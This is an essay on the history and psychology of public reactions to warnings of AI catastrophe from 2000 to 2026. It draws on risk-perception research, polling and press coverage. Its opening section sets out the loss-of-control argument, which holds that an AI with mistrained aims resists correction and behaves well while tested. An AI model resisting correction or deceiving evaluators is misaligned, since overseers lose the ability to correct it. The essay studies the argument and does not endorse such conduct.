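# Why the public dismissed or accepted warnings of AI catastrophe, 2000 to 2026

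## The argument and the study of how people judge risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence, through misuse or by acting on its own, causes deaths or loss of human control on a civilisational scale. Existential risk covers the cases that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Since about 2000, a small but growing group of researchers and writers has argued that this danger is real. For years hardly anyone outside the group took notice, but by autumn 2026 most Americans polled said they were concerned.

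There are several possible explanations for that change and for the long indifference before it. People may have trouble taking unprecedented dangers seriously. They may have doubted the argument for good reasons until the evidence changed. They may have followed people they trusted or reacted to events in the news, or their answers may have depended on which question the pollster asked. In the 1970s, psychologists began to study such reactions to nuclear power and pesticides, and their work makes each explanation more precise.

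### The argument in its simplest form

1. Companies build AI systems that plan and act with growing skill. They may eventually build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.
2. Nobody writes the aims of such a system into it line by line. Developers train it, rewarding behaviour that looks right, and training can leave it with aims that differ from the ones they had in mind. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend.
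3. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has money and computing power, and meets no interference. A system with the wrong aims therefore has a reason to resist correction.
4. If the system is capable enough, people fail to regain control. They die, or lose their say over the future, as a side effect of whatever it is doing.

The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone, but its conclusion depends on all four steps. Someone might give the steps probabilities of 80%, 40%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiply them to get 8%. A more doubtful reader might choose 50%, 10%, 20% and 20%, and get 0.2%. These results differ by a factor of forty, though neither person has made an error of logic.

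Much of the serious dispute concerns the aims that training produces. Sceptics say either that developers will notice wrong aims through small failures and correct them long before a system is dangerous, or that trained systems hold no lasting aims. Proponents answer that a system capable enough to be dangerous may notice when people are testing it and behave well until the testing ends.

Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control. It occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by attacking a power grid or creating a new pathogen. Making the system obey its user gives no protection against misuse, but keeping dangerous abilities away from dangerous people might. The two dangers also feel different, because people are used to the idea of a terrorist with a better weapon but know of software escaping human control mainly from films. A survey question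 about "catastrophe from AI" can cover both, so a person who says yes may have either in mind.

### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In the late 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data on the risks that society already tolerates in return for benefits to work out how safe a technology must be before people accept it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, power mowers, handguns and nuclear power.

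Some participants scored each item's risk of death, and others scored its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item on their list a 10, and an item twice as risky (or beneficial) a 20. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and whether skill or care can avert the harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely death is if something goes wrong.

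Answers on the nine scales overlap, in that people who call a hazard new also tend to call it poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie such overlaps. Two dimensions captured 80% of the variation in the 1978 ratings. Researchers came to call them unknown risk, which is how new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood a hazard feels, and dread risk, which is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary it feels. The first study did not separate them cleanly. Its gut-dread scale had a loading, or correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.67 with one dimension and 0.60 with the other. Slovic's later studies, which he summarised in the journal *Science* in 1987, used more hazards and more scales, and established the two dimensions in their current form.

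According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article on this research, people considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They thought microwave ovens had delayed effects that were not well known, but they also saw the risk as voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the risks in much the same order as people had 35 years earlier (the correlation was 0.83). Dread accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21%, while the share for unknown risk fell from 59% to 47%. However, these figures are based on averages over small groups, and averaging makes individuals look more consistent than they are.

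Slovic's 1987 article also compared lay rankings of 30 items with those of professional risk assessors. League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Both groups put motor vehicles at or near the top. The experts' order followed the yearly death toll. Lay people got parts of that toll wrong, but this doesn't explain why they ranked nuclear power first. When researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year, lay people gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list and still called it the riskiest, because they were thinking of an unusually deadly year.

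Experts and the public can agree on the facts and still disagree about the risk, because the public considers things that a death rate leaves out. This comparison is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because the experts have no death toll to go by and must also rely on argument and on analogy with smaller failures.

### Nuclear power, cars and AI catastrophe

The ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected give exact positions for two of these hazards. The entries for AI catastrophe are inferred from the argument above and do not measure anyone's opinion.

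| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | AI catastrophe (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | High: one company's system could endanger everyone |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | High: the harm lies in the future |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | High |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.15 | High: experts disagree |
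| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | Low: no personal skill helps |
| New to old | 3.73 | 5.70 | Low: the hazard is new |
| Chronic to catastrophic | 5.97 | 4.10 | At the top, by definition |
| Calm to gut dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | Uncertain |
| Not fatal to fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | High |

An item's position on the map can be estimated by averaging how far its ratings are from the mean of all 30 items, in standard deviations, with the sign flipped where a low number means more dread or less knowledge. On the five scales that mainly measure dread (involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic, gut dread, fatal), nuclear power averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and cars 0.2. On the four scales for unknown risk, nuclear power averages 0.9 above the mean and cars 0.8 below. This method is rough, and Fox-Glassman and Weber's own factor scores, which weight the scales differently,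 put nuclear power only tenth of 30 on unknown risk, well down from its extreme position in 1978.

For most of the period since 2000, AI catastrophe was not among the hazards that alarmed the public most. It should have been, because it would score at least as high as nuclear power on dread and well above it on unknown risk.

One reason is that none of the nine scales measures how likely people think the harm is, and the severity scale has them assume that the mishap has already happened. A person can therefore rate AI catastrophe as fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary while regarding it as fiction. That disbelief would show in the gut-dread row. An AI catastrophe has every property that usually comes with dread, but people may not feel dread because they have no burned cities or hospital wards to remember.

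People may also be less alarmed by a hazard because it is unknown. In the 2013 data, perceived risk rose with dread and fell almost equally with how unknown the risk was. The hazards ranked as riskiest included handguns and smoking, which are widely understood. If the same held for AI, its novelty would offset part of the effect of dread. But it may well not hold, because all 30 items were established activities and technologies, unlike AI catastrophe.

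People who see a large risk do not always want anything done about it. Handguns had the highest perceived risk in 2013, at 77, but participants on average wanted them almost no safer than they were. Motor vehicles scored 50, and the participants who had judged risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. They wanted nuclear power, which scored 64, to be 2.5 times safer. Across all 30 items, perceived risk no longer predicted the demand for more safety, although it clearly had in 1978. There were only 75 participants, so the individual figures are shaky. Even so, a poll showing that people worry about AI does not by itself show that they want action.

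*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of messages about AI, adds some obstacles particular to warnings of extinction. People avoid thinking about death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a fast-improving technology seems to improve more slowly than it does. And listeners can't connect a story about everyone's death to their own lives the way they can connect a threatened job.

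### Feelings, memories and very large numbers

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling. The main evidence for it is a pattern that Ali Alhakami and Slovic described in 1994, in which people who think a technology useful tend to think it safe, and people who think it risky tend to see little use in it. If anything, one would expect actual risks and benefits to rise together, since society has little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that does no good. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether feeling could explain the pattern. They told people about only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, or only its risks, and found that this could also change judgements of the other quality, in the direction expected if both came from one overall feeling. Time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened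 the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

Yet Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between the average risk and average benefit of their 30 items, and neither did the 1978 study. The designs explain much of this, because the inverse link arises within one person's judgements. In both studies, one group judged the risks and another judged the benefits, so no one's feelings could influence both answers.

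The affect heuristic, or something very like it, appears in attitudes to AI too. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 Germans each rate 15 short statements, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. Perceived risk and perceived benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how positively people valued the scenarios, and benefit carried more weight than risk. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. The 96.4% figure is high enough to be somewhat suspicious. The answers may be so closely related because they all express the same liking or dislike, as the affect heuristic would predict.

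Concern about AI catastrophe can rise because people have come to dislike AI for other reasons. Someone who resents AI for taking illustrators' work may rate its danger higher, and someone who enjoys a chatbot may rate it lower, although neither has learned anything about loss of control.

People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This habit, called availability, helps to explain why an unprecedented danger gets little attention. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* reviews the classic findings as part of an early case for taking extinction seriously. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes. Barbara Combs and Slovic then counted the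 deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated with the papers' selection of deaths at 0.85 and 0.89.

Floods are the closest comparison for a disaster that has not happened yet. People have declined flood insurance even when heavy government subsidies put it far below its fair price. The geographer Robert Kates wrote in 1962 that people who live on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience" and prepare for nothing worse than the worst flood they remember. Ian Burton and colleagues later described what happens after engineers build a dam. Small floods stop, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up. People also skip insurance for other reasons, such as a tight budget or the expectation of government aid. But they may judge AI by experience in the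 same way, taking the wrong answers and clumsy pictures they have seen as a measure of the worst it can do.

Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the availability heuristic should make people underrate the risk. But it can also make them overrate it. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), a review of biases that could affect judgements of AI, notes that a recent film about killer robots or a run of headlines about doom could make the danger feel more probable than the evidence warrants. A company that keeps repeating that its products are safe could make the danger feel less probable. The absence of examples is also evidence. Earlier predictions of the end of the world have all failed, and a person can reasonably give that record some weight, whether or not AI turns out to be the exception.

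Scope neglect is concern that barely grows as the number of people or animals at risk grows. In the standard demonstration, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000.

The usual explanation is that people picture one bird with oil on its wings and decide how much to pay based on that image. Critics reply that the money was hypothetical, that each group saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, and that surveys which describe the choice more concretely find more sensitivity to scale. Even a weaker effect would matter here, because the argument about AI relies so heavily on scale. A small chance of eight billion deaths is an enormous expected loss, but if "everyone" moves people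 little more than "many thousands" does, they will mostly notice that the chance is small.

### How alarm spreads, and whom people believe

The studies described so far gave people questionnaires to answer alone, but most people learn about hazards from others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why dangers that specialists consider minor sometimes cause enormous alarm while well-documented ones cause little. Their examples of neglected dangers included indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. An example of great alarm over a minor danger was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules and reduced the operation of reactors around the world.

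The social amplification of risk is the process by which media, experts and institutions make public concern about a hazard grow or shrink. An event or report sends out signals, which are picked up by "stations" such as scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station drops part of the message, strengthens another part, attaches a meaning and passes on the altered version. People then act on what they have heard, and the consequences can spread well beyond the original hazard. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25% for every producer.

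Kasperson and colleagues expected amplification to depend on how much information circulates, how dramatic it is, what symbols come with it and whether experts dispute it in public. A large volume of information can raise concern whether or not it is accurate. Disputes among experts make people wonder whether anyone understands the hazard, and people who are already afraid are likely to become more afraid. People who do not yet fear the hazard might just as well take the same dispute as a reason to ignore it.

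People also judged an event by what it seemed to say about future danger. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond the victims' families, because everyone knows how trains go wrong. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can frighten a whole country if it suggests that the people in charge do not understand their own system. Kasperson and colleagues thought that regulators or company officials resigning "in conscience" could also send such a signal, because the public would conclude that managers were hiding the danger.

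The theory's obvious weakness is that it covers both amplification and its opposite, so it can describe almost any outcome after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. Researchers have since applied it to Twitter posts about AI, among other things, and experiments can test parts of it. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills gave people balanced information on a high-dread or low-dread topic and had them pass it along a chain, each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially for the high-dread topic. Showing people the balanced original again did not correct this.

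How much a station can achieve depends on whether people believe it. *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2010) treats trust as one of the main determinants of perceived risk. Slovic's best-known finding on the subject comes from a 1993 study in which he gave students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant near their home and asked how far each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news changed trust much more than good news did. The only good news with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens with legal power to close the plant. Slovic concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle.

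Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But Britons already disliked genetically modified food, so they may have given bad news more weight because it fitted what they believed. In that case, the asymmetry would depend on the audience's prior beliefs as much as on how trust works in general. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, likewise found in two surveys that people's existing trust matters alongside the kind of news they get. A trusted AI company can probably survive an accident that would ruin a distrusted one. The principle also applies to people who warn of disaster, who may lose more credibility when a disaster doesn't happen by the date they predicted than they gain from several correct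 predictions.

Cultural cognition is people's tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of their group. The idea grew out of *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies choose which dangers to fear. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues developed it through survey research. They place people on two axes, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to discount environmental and industrial risks, because admitting them would invite limits on the commerce they value. Egalitarian communitarians are already suspicious of commerce and industry and readily believe in the same risks.

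Their 2009 experiment tested opinions about nanotechnology, which most Americans then knew almost nothing about. Participants who received no information showed no cultural divide, but those who read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits split along the familiar cultural lines. Opinion about a new technology like AI might therefore have little to do with group loyalty until prominent people on one side adopt the issue. Researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that scales of cultural values explained only a small part of the variation in how individuals judge risks.

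### Four ways to ask the public

A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity this century might agree that reducing that risk should be a global priority, say 5% when asked for a probability, pick nuclear war and climate change from a list of threats, and talk about her rent when asked what worries her. These answers don't contradict each other, but a newspaper could use them to support four different headlines.

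Surveys usually get the highest figures when they ask people whether they agree with a statement. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and some tend to say yes whatever the statement is. An answer from someone who had never thought about AI and extinction before the interview also counts as much as one from someone who thinks about little else.

Survey answers given as probabilities can be less exact than they look. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that when it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A minority with very high answers can raise an average a lot, and even the median hides the cluster of answers near zero. Some people also say "fifty per cent" when they mean they have no idea. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is existential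 risk) reports that many people asked for a probability "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk in AI.

People can worry about a threat and still rank it low because other threats worry them more. In a 2023 poll, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction one by one, and AI came fifth. 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the share for AI fell between the 52% for climate change and the 42% for an act of God. When YouGov asked people that year to choose up to three likely causes from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. The share choosing AI was less than half the share who had been concerned about it in the other poll, and the main difference was that people had to choose.

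Surveys of unprompted mention ask people to name dangers without giving them a list, and count those who bring up AI. This method comes closest to measuring salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds and how far it affects what they do. Rethink Priorities used open questions of this kind in Britain and concluded that AI risk was no longer a wholly niche concern, but troubled the public much less than nuclear weapons or the climate. The method misses people who know the argument well but rank AI fourth among their concerns, and its results depend on the question asked. "What could cause human extinction?" strongly prompts people to think of AI, whereas someone who answers "What are the most important problems facing the country?" with AI has very likely been worrying about it for some time.

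## 2000–2013: a warning that reached few people

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published a long warning by Bill Joy. Its readers had reason to trust Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) could drive humanity to extinction.

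### Bill Joy's essay and the replies

Joy worried most about things that copy themselves. An engineered virus or a molecular machine can keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes once, and he thought small groups would soon be able to make such things with knowledge alone. He also expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person, and that such a robot could build improved copies of itself. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete people for resources, much as North American mammals had displaced most of South America's marsupials.

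Joy's argument differs slightly from the four-step one set out earlier. In his account, robots displace people by outcompeting them, or because people come to depend on them too much to switch them off. He said little about how a machine might end up with aims its makers never intended. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since companies were developing these technologies for ordinary markets.

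For a week or two the essay reached many people. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short news item, lists his appearances between 13 and 17 March, which included NPR, CNN, *Good Morning America* and Fox News. His own industry was less interested. The headline on the report by Chaudhry (2000), *Valley to Bill Joy*, ended in a row of Zs. Moravec told her that people turning into robots was "both inevitable and desirable". The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle thought relinquishment foolish because other countries would carry on. Others complained that scientists had discussed all this years before. Joy said that "ordinary people seem more able to get the point", and a little evidence supports him. *Wired* printed replies from 85 readers in July, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a disappointed post to a mailing list hostile to the essay, describes most of them as favourable. But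 magazine letters come from people who cared enough to write, and editors choose which to print.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid wrote a more substantial reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear plant in every home and pessimists expected Armageddon. Neither came, because protesters, regulators and treaties slowed the technology. Brown and Duguid expected society to steer robotics the same way. They also thought the worry premature, because robots could not learn "in any significant way" and computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old.

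The first point is weaker than it looks, because society steers a technology only after enough people have taken some warning seriously. Brown and Duguid half conceded this when they wrote that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted. If so, Brown and Duguid's optimism depended on people listening to Joy. The second point fairly described the machines of 2000, but it would lose its force if machines began to learn.

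### A small circle of advocates

After 2000, most of the people who kept working on the argument were outside computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build superintelligence, and only later came to think it might be lethal. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines outthink people and change becomes too fast to follow.

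The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its academic vocabulary. His 2002 paper on existential risks brought that term into common use and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, along with nuclear war and engineered disease. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. His 2003 paper used the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both examples centred on a capable system faithfully pursuing the wrong aim, an idea Joy had mostly left out.

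Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. A university affiliation makes a strange claim easier to take seriously, but none of these founders had made a career in AI research.

Their audience was small and already interested in the far future. A report in the magazine *Reason* (2007) describes transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, debating whether a self-improving AI could escape onto the internet. One of them pointed to the Storm worm, malicious software then said to have infected over 50 million computers, as a small example of what might follow.

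### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked a panel of leading AI researchers to consider where their field was heading. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report by the panel's chairs, describes "overall skepticism" about a singularity, the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, and an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One group of panellists proposed telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs remarked that AI researchers found the field's pace "somewhat disappointing". Even so, the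 panel wanted more research on checking how complex systems might behave, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was.

Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and did not explain the reasons for the scepticism, which not every panellist shared. One panellist, David McAllester, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines would definitely outthink humans some day and might do so within a couple of decades. Fortnow, who reported this in his blog post *The Singularity* (2009), disagreed because he thought people think in ways computers never can.

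Newspaper readers got a different impression. A month before the interim report came out, *The New York Times* ran *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) on its front page. The article opened with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. A photograph of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" The article mentioned only further down that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about criminals, lost jobs and machines that kill autonomously. Horvitz compared the excitement about superintelligent machines to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

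This is a small-scale example of social amplification, but the alarming version did not worry everyone. Fortnow thought it read like "a bad science fiction story". On one discussion site, the first commenter under the heading *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009) wrote that people had been saying such things for decades without evidence.

### Bias or reasonable doubt?

Yudkowsky had already offered an explanation for reactions like these in a chapter on cognitive biases, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter covered ten findings from psychology that could lead people to misjudge a danger to the whole species, including availability and scope neglect, both described earlier. Several of the others apply to AI, though they don't all bias judgment in the same direction.

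One possible explanation is bystander apathy. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came under the door of a waiting room. 75% of people waiting alone reported it, but only 10% did when two confederates in the room ignored it. Each person looks at the others, sees calm faces and decides that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that people who ask why nobody is acting on an existential risk may be doing the same. But AI researchers, unlike the others in the waiting room, did know more than the people who took their calm as reassurance, at least about the machines of the day.

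The affect heuristic fits Joy's colleagues better. Yudkowsky gave himself as an example, since he had expected more good from AI than from anything else and it had caused him "not the least anxiety". The heuristic could explain some of the indifference in Silicon Valley, but hardly that of people who had no great hopes for AI.

The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that contains it. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a break, and gave a higher figure. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or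 about 52%. Yudkowsky concluded that people would underrate the risk of extinction, since it has many possible causes. For AI alone, though, the conjunction fallacy can lead people to overrate the danger, because the argument needs all four of its steps, and a vivid telling could make them seem more likely together than the least likely step is by itself.

Overconfidence also affects both sides. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to 1,000 general-knowledge questions. About 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. That ought to trouble anyone who is certain that machines will never match people. Yudkowsky had been overconfident too. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most probably in 2018. By 2006 he called this "complete gibberish" and asked where he had got the numbers.

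None of these experiments concerned AI or extinction, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks. He had shown only that people could be dismissing the danger because of bias.

The rival explanation is that disbelief was a sensible response to what people could see. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, drove practically blind, according to Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, in *Intelligence Explosion*. In 2009 it was news that a robot could open doors and find an electrical outlet. AI's promoters had repeatedly promised too much, and research money had dried up in the "AI winters" that followed. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's technology chief, told *New York Times* reporter Markoff (2000) that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology.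 The panel's experts were also mostly unpersuaded by the warnings.

Some of these reasons were better than others. The absence of incidents was very weak evidence of safety, because systems that weak would have caused no catastrophe even if a superintelligent one would. Their weakness was good evidence that the danger was not close, but it did little to show that the danger would never come. The experts' opinion deserved more weight, though they knew existing systems better than future ones and had not published their reasoning. They may also have had motives of their own. Galanos notes in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that researchers who built AI from explicit symbols and rules were wary after the AI winters and often criticised talk of existential risk.

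The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If doubt rested on evidence, it should weaken as machines improve, even if nobody has been hurt. This seems to have happened among researchers. Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and struck the panel as "too alarmist". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear.

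The same advance undercut one of the better objections to Joy. In a reply that *Wired* printed in *Letters to the Editor* in 2000, Jim Davies argued that faster computers would not help much, because the bottleneck was understanding intelligence. Selman credited the success of neural networks largely to far more computing power and data, applied to ideas from the 1980s that many researchers had given up on. Davies's objection turned out to be largely wrong, but it was reasonable in 2000, and the error does not show that he was biased.

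Selman's recollection is only one person's account, and a defender of Yudkowsky could reply that availability bias would predict the same change, because a machine that can see makes the danger easier to imagine. Still, the evidence favours reasonable doubt over bias as the explanation for researchers' scepticism, at least about timing. It is less useful for explaining the public's response, since most people had probably never considered the argument and so needed neither bias nor a good reason to ignore it.

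Yudkowsky warned against using his list of biases to discredit opponents. Any uncomfortable truth, he wrote, will resemble some psychological error, and someone who knows many biases can find one in every argument he dislikes. He said critics should first show where their opponents have the facts wrong, and asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" The advice applied equally to those who dismissed the warnings. Myhrvold attributed predictions of doom to fear of change, and Horvitz likened believers in the singularity to people awaiting the Rapture. Either may have been right about the psychology, but that would not settle the technical question of how fast a machine could improve itself.

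### Skynet, Hal and the Borg

Joy had grown up on Isaac Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek*. He had "always felt sentient robots were in the realm of science fiction" until 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. In his essay, Joy wondered why the Borg, the half-mechanical conquerors in *Star Trek*, had not worried him sooner. He told Markoff that many people saw the subject as science fiction "and as a result they haven't taken it seriously".

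Films had given everyone a picture of the danger, which most unprecedented hazards lack. A journalist could mention "Hal", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and readers would understand. But the films also marked the danger as entertainment. Brown and Duguid dismissed "Terminator-like fantasies" of robot armies. A New Jersey newspaper presented Joy's warning under the question "Star Trek or Terminator?" (Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*). In *Be afraid* (2012), an opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times*, the novelist William Hertling used a joke to make a reasonable point about timelines. He said that a robotic cat in the street would mean human-level AI was ten years off, and that he would then be "grabbing my kids and heading for the hills".

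Yudkowsky thought films misled believers too. In anchoring experiments, a number that people know to be irrelevant still pulls their estimates towards it. Asking whether Einstein first visited America before or after 1215, for example, shifts people's guesses about the real date. He suspected that a two-hour film has a stronger effect, and that reporters who mention *The Terminator* treat it as something that has already happened once and might happen again. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. Readers who reject the idea of a robot army have not yet considered Bostrom's calculator scenario, which differs in its details. Film robots tend to hate people, have metal bodies and lose in the end, whereas the AI in Bostrom's scenario has no ill will and leaves no time for anyone to stop it.

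Films plausibly made people both picture the danger and discount it, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky was extrapolating from anchoring experiments, such as one that asked people to guess when Einstein first visited the United States. He cited no experiment on whether watching *The Terminator* changes how worried people are about AI.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Opinion polls about AI were rare in these years, so newspaper coverage has to serve as a substitute. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. (Horvitz also convened the Asilomar panel.) They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph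 was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, then marked which hopes and fears from a list it mentioned. One fear on the list was "loss of control", with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

One worker's tick was enough for a paragraph to count. Fast and Horvitz had checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Requiring two ticks removed these errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

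AI's share of the paper's articles hit its lowest point in 1995 and began to climb steeply only in late 2009, so Joy's week on television did not start a lasting rise in coverage. Fast and Horvitz could not identify what caused the climb, but they noted that it followed new successes with neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

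The share of AI articles that expressed worry about losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level, but that level was almost zero. There were 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than three for every hundred paragraphs coded. The count runs to 2016, so it includes the better-known warnings that came after 2013.

Fast and Horvitz read the trend as a sign that more of the public believed dangerous AI might come soon. As a check, they trained a program to detect the same worry in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and it rose there too. However, a paragraph that raised the fear in order to dismiss it could be counted the same way as one that shared it. To illustrate the growing fear that people would lose control of AI, they used the opening of the 2009 *Times* story about Asilomar, a meeting of researchers who mostly doubted that this would happen.

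## 2014–2018: famous names bring attention and expert rebuttals

Until 2014 the warnings came mostly from people the public had never heard of. Then Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates repeated them. The argument reached a far larger audience, and AI researchers who disagreed began to answer in public.

### Hawking, Bostrom, Musk and Gates

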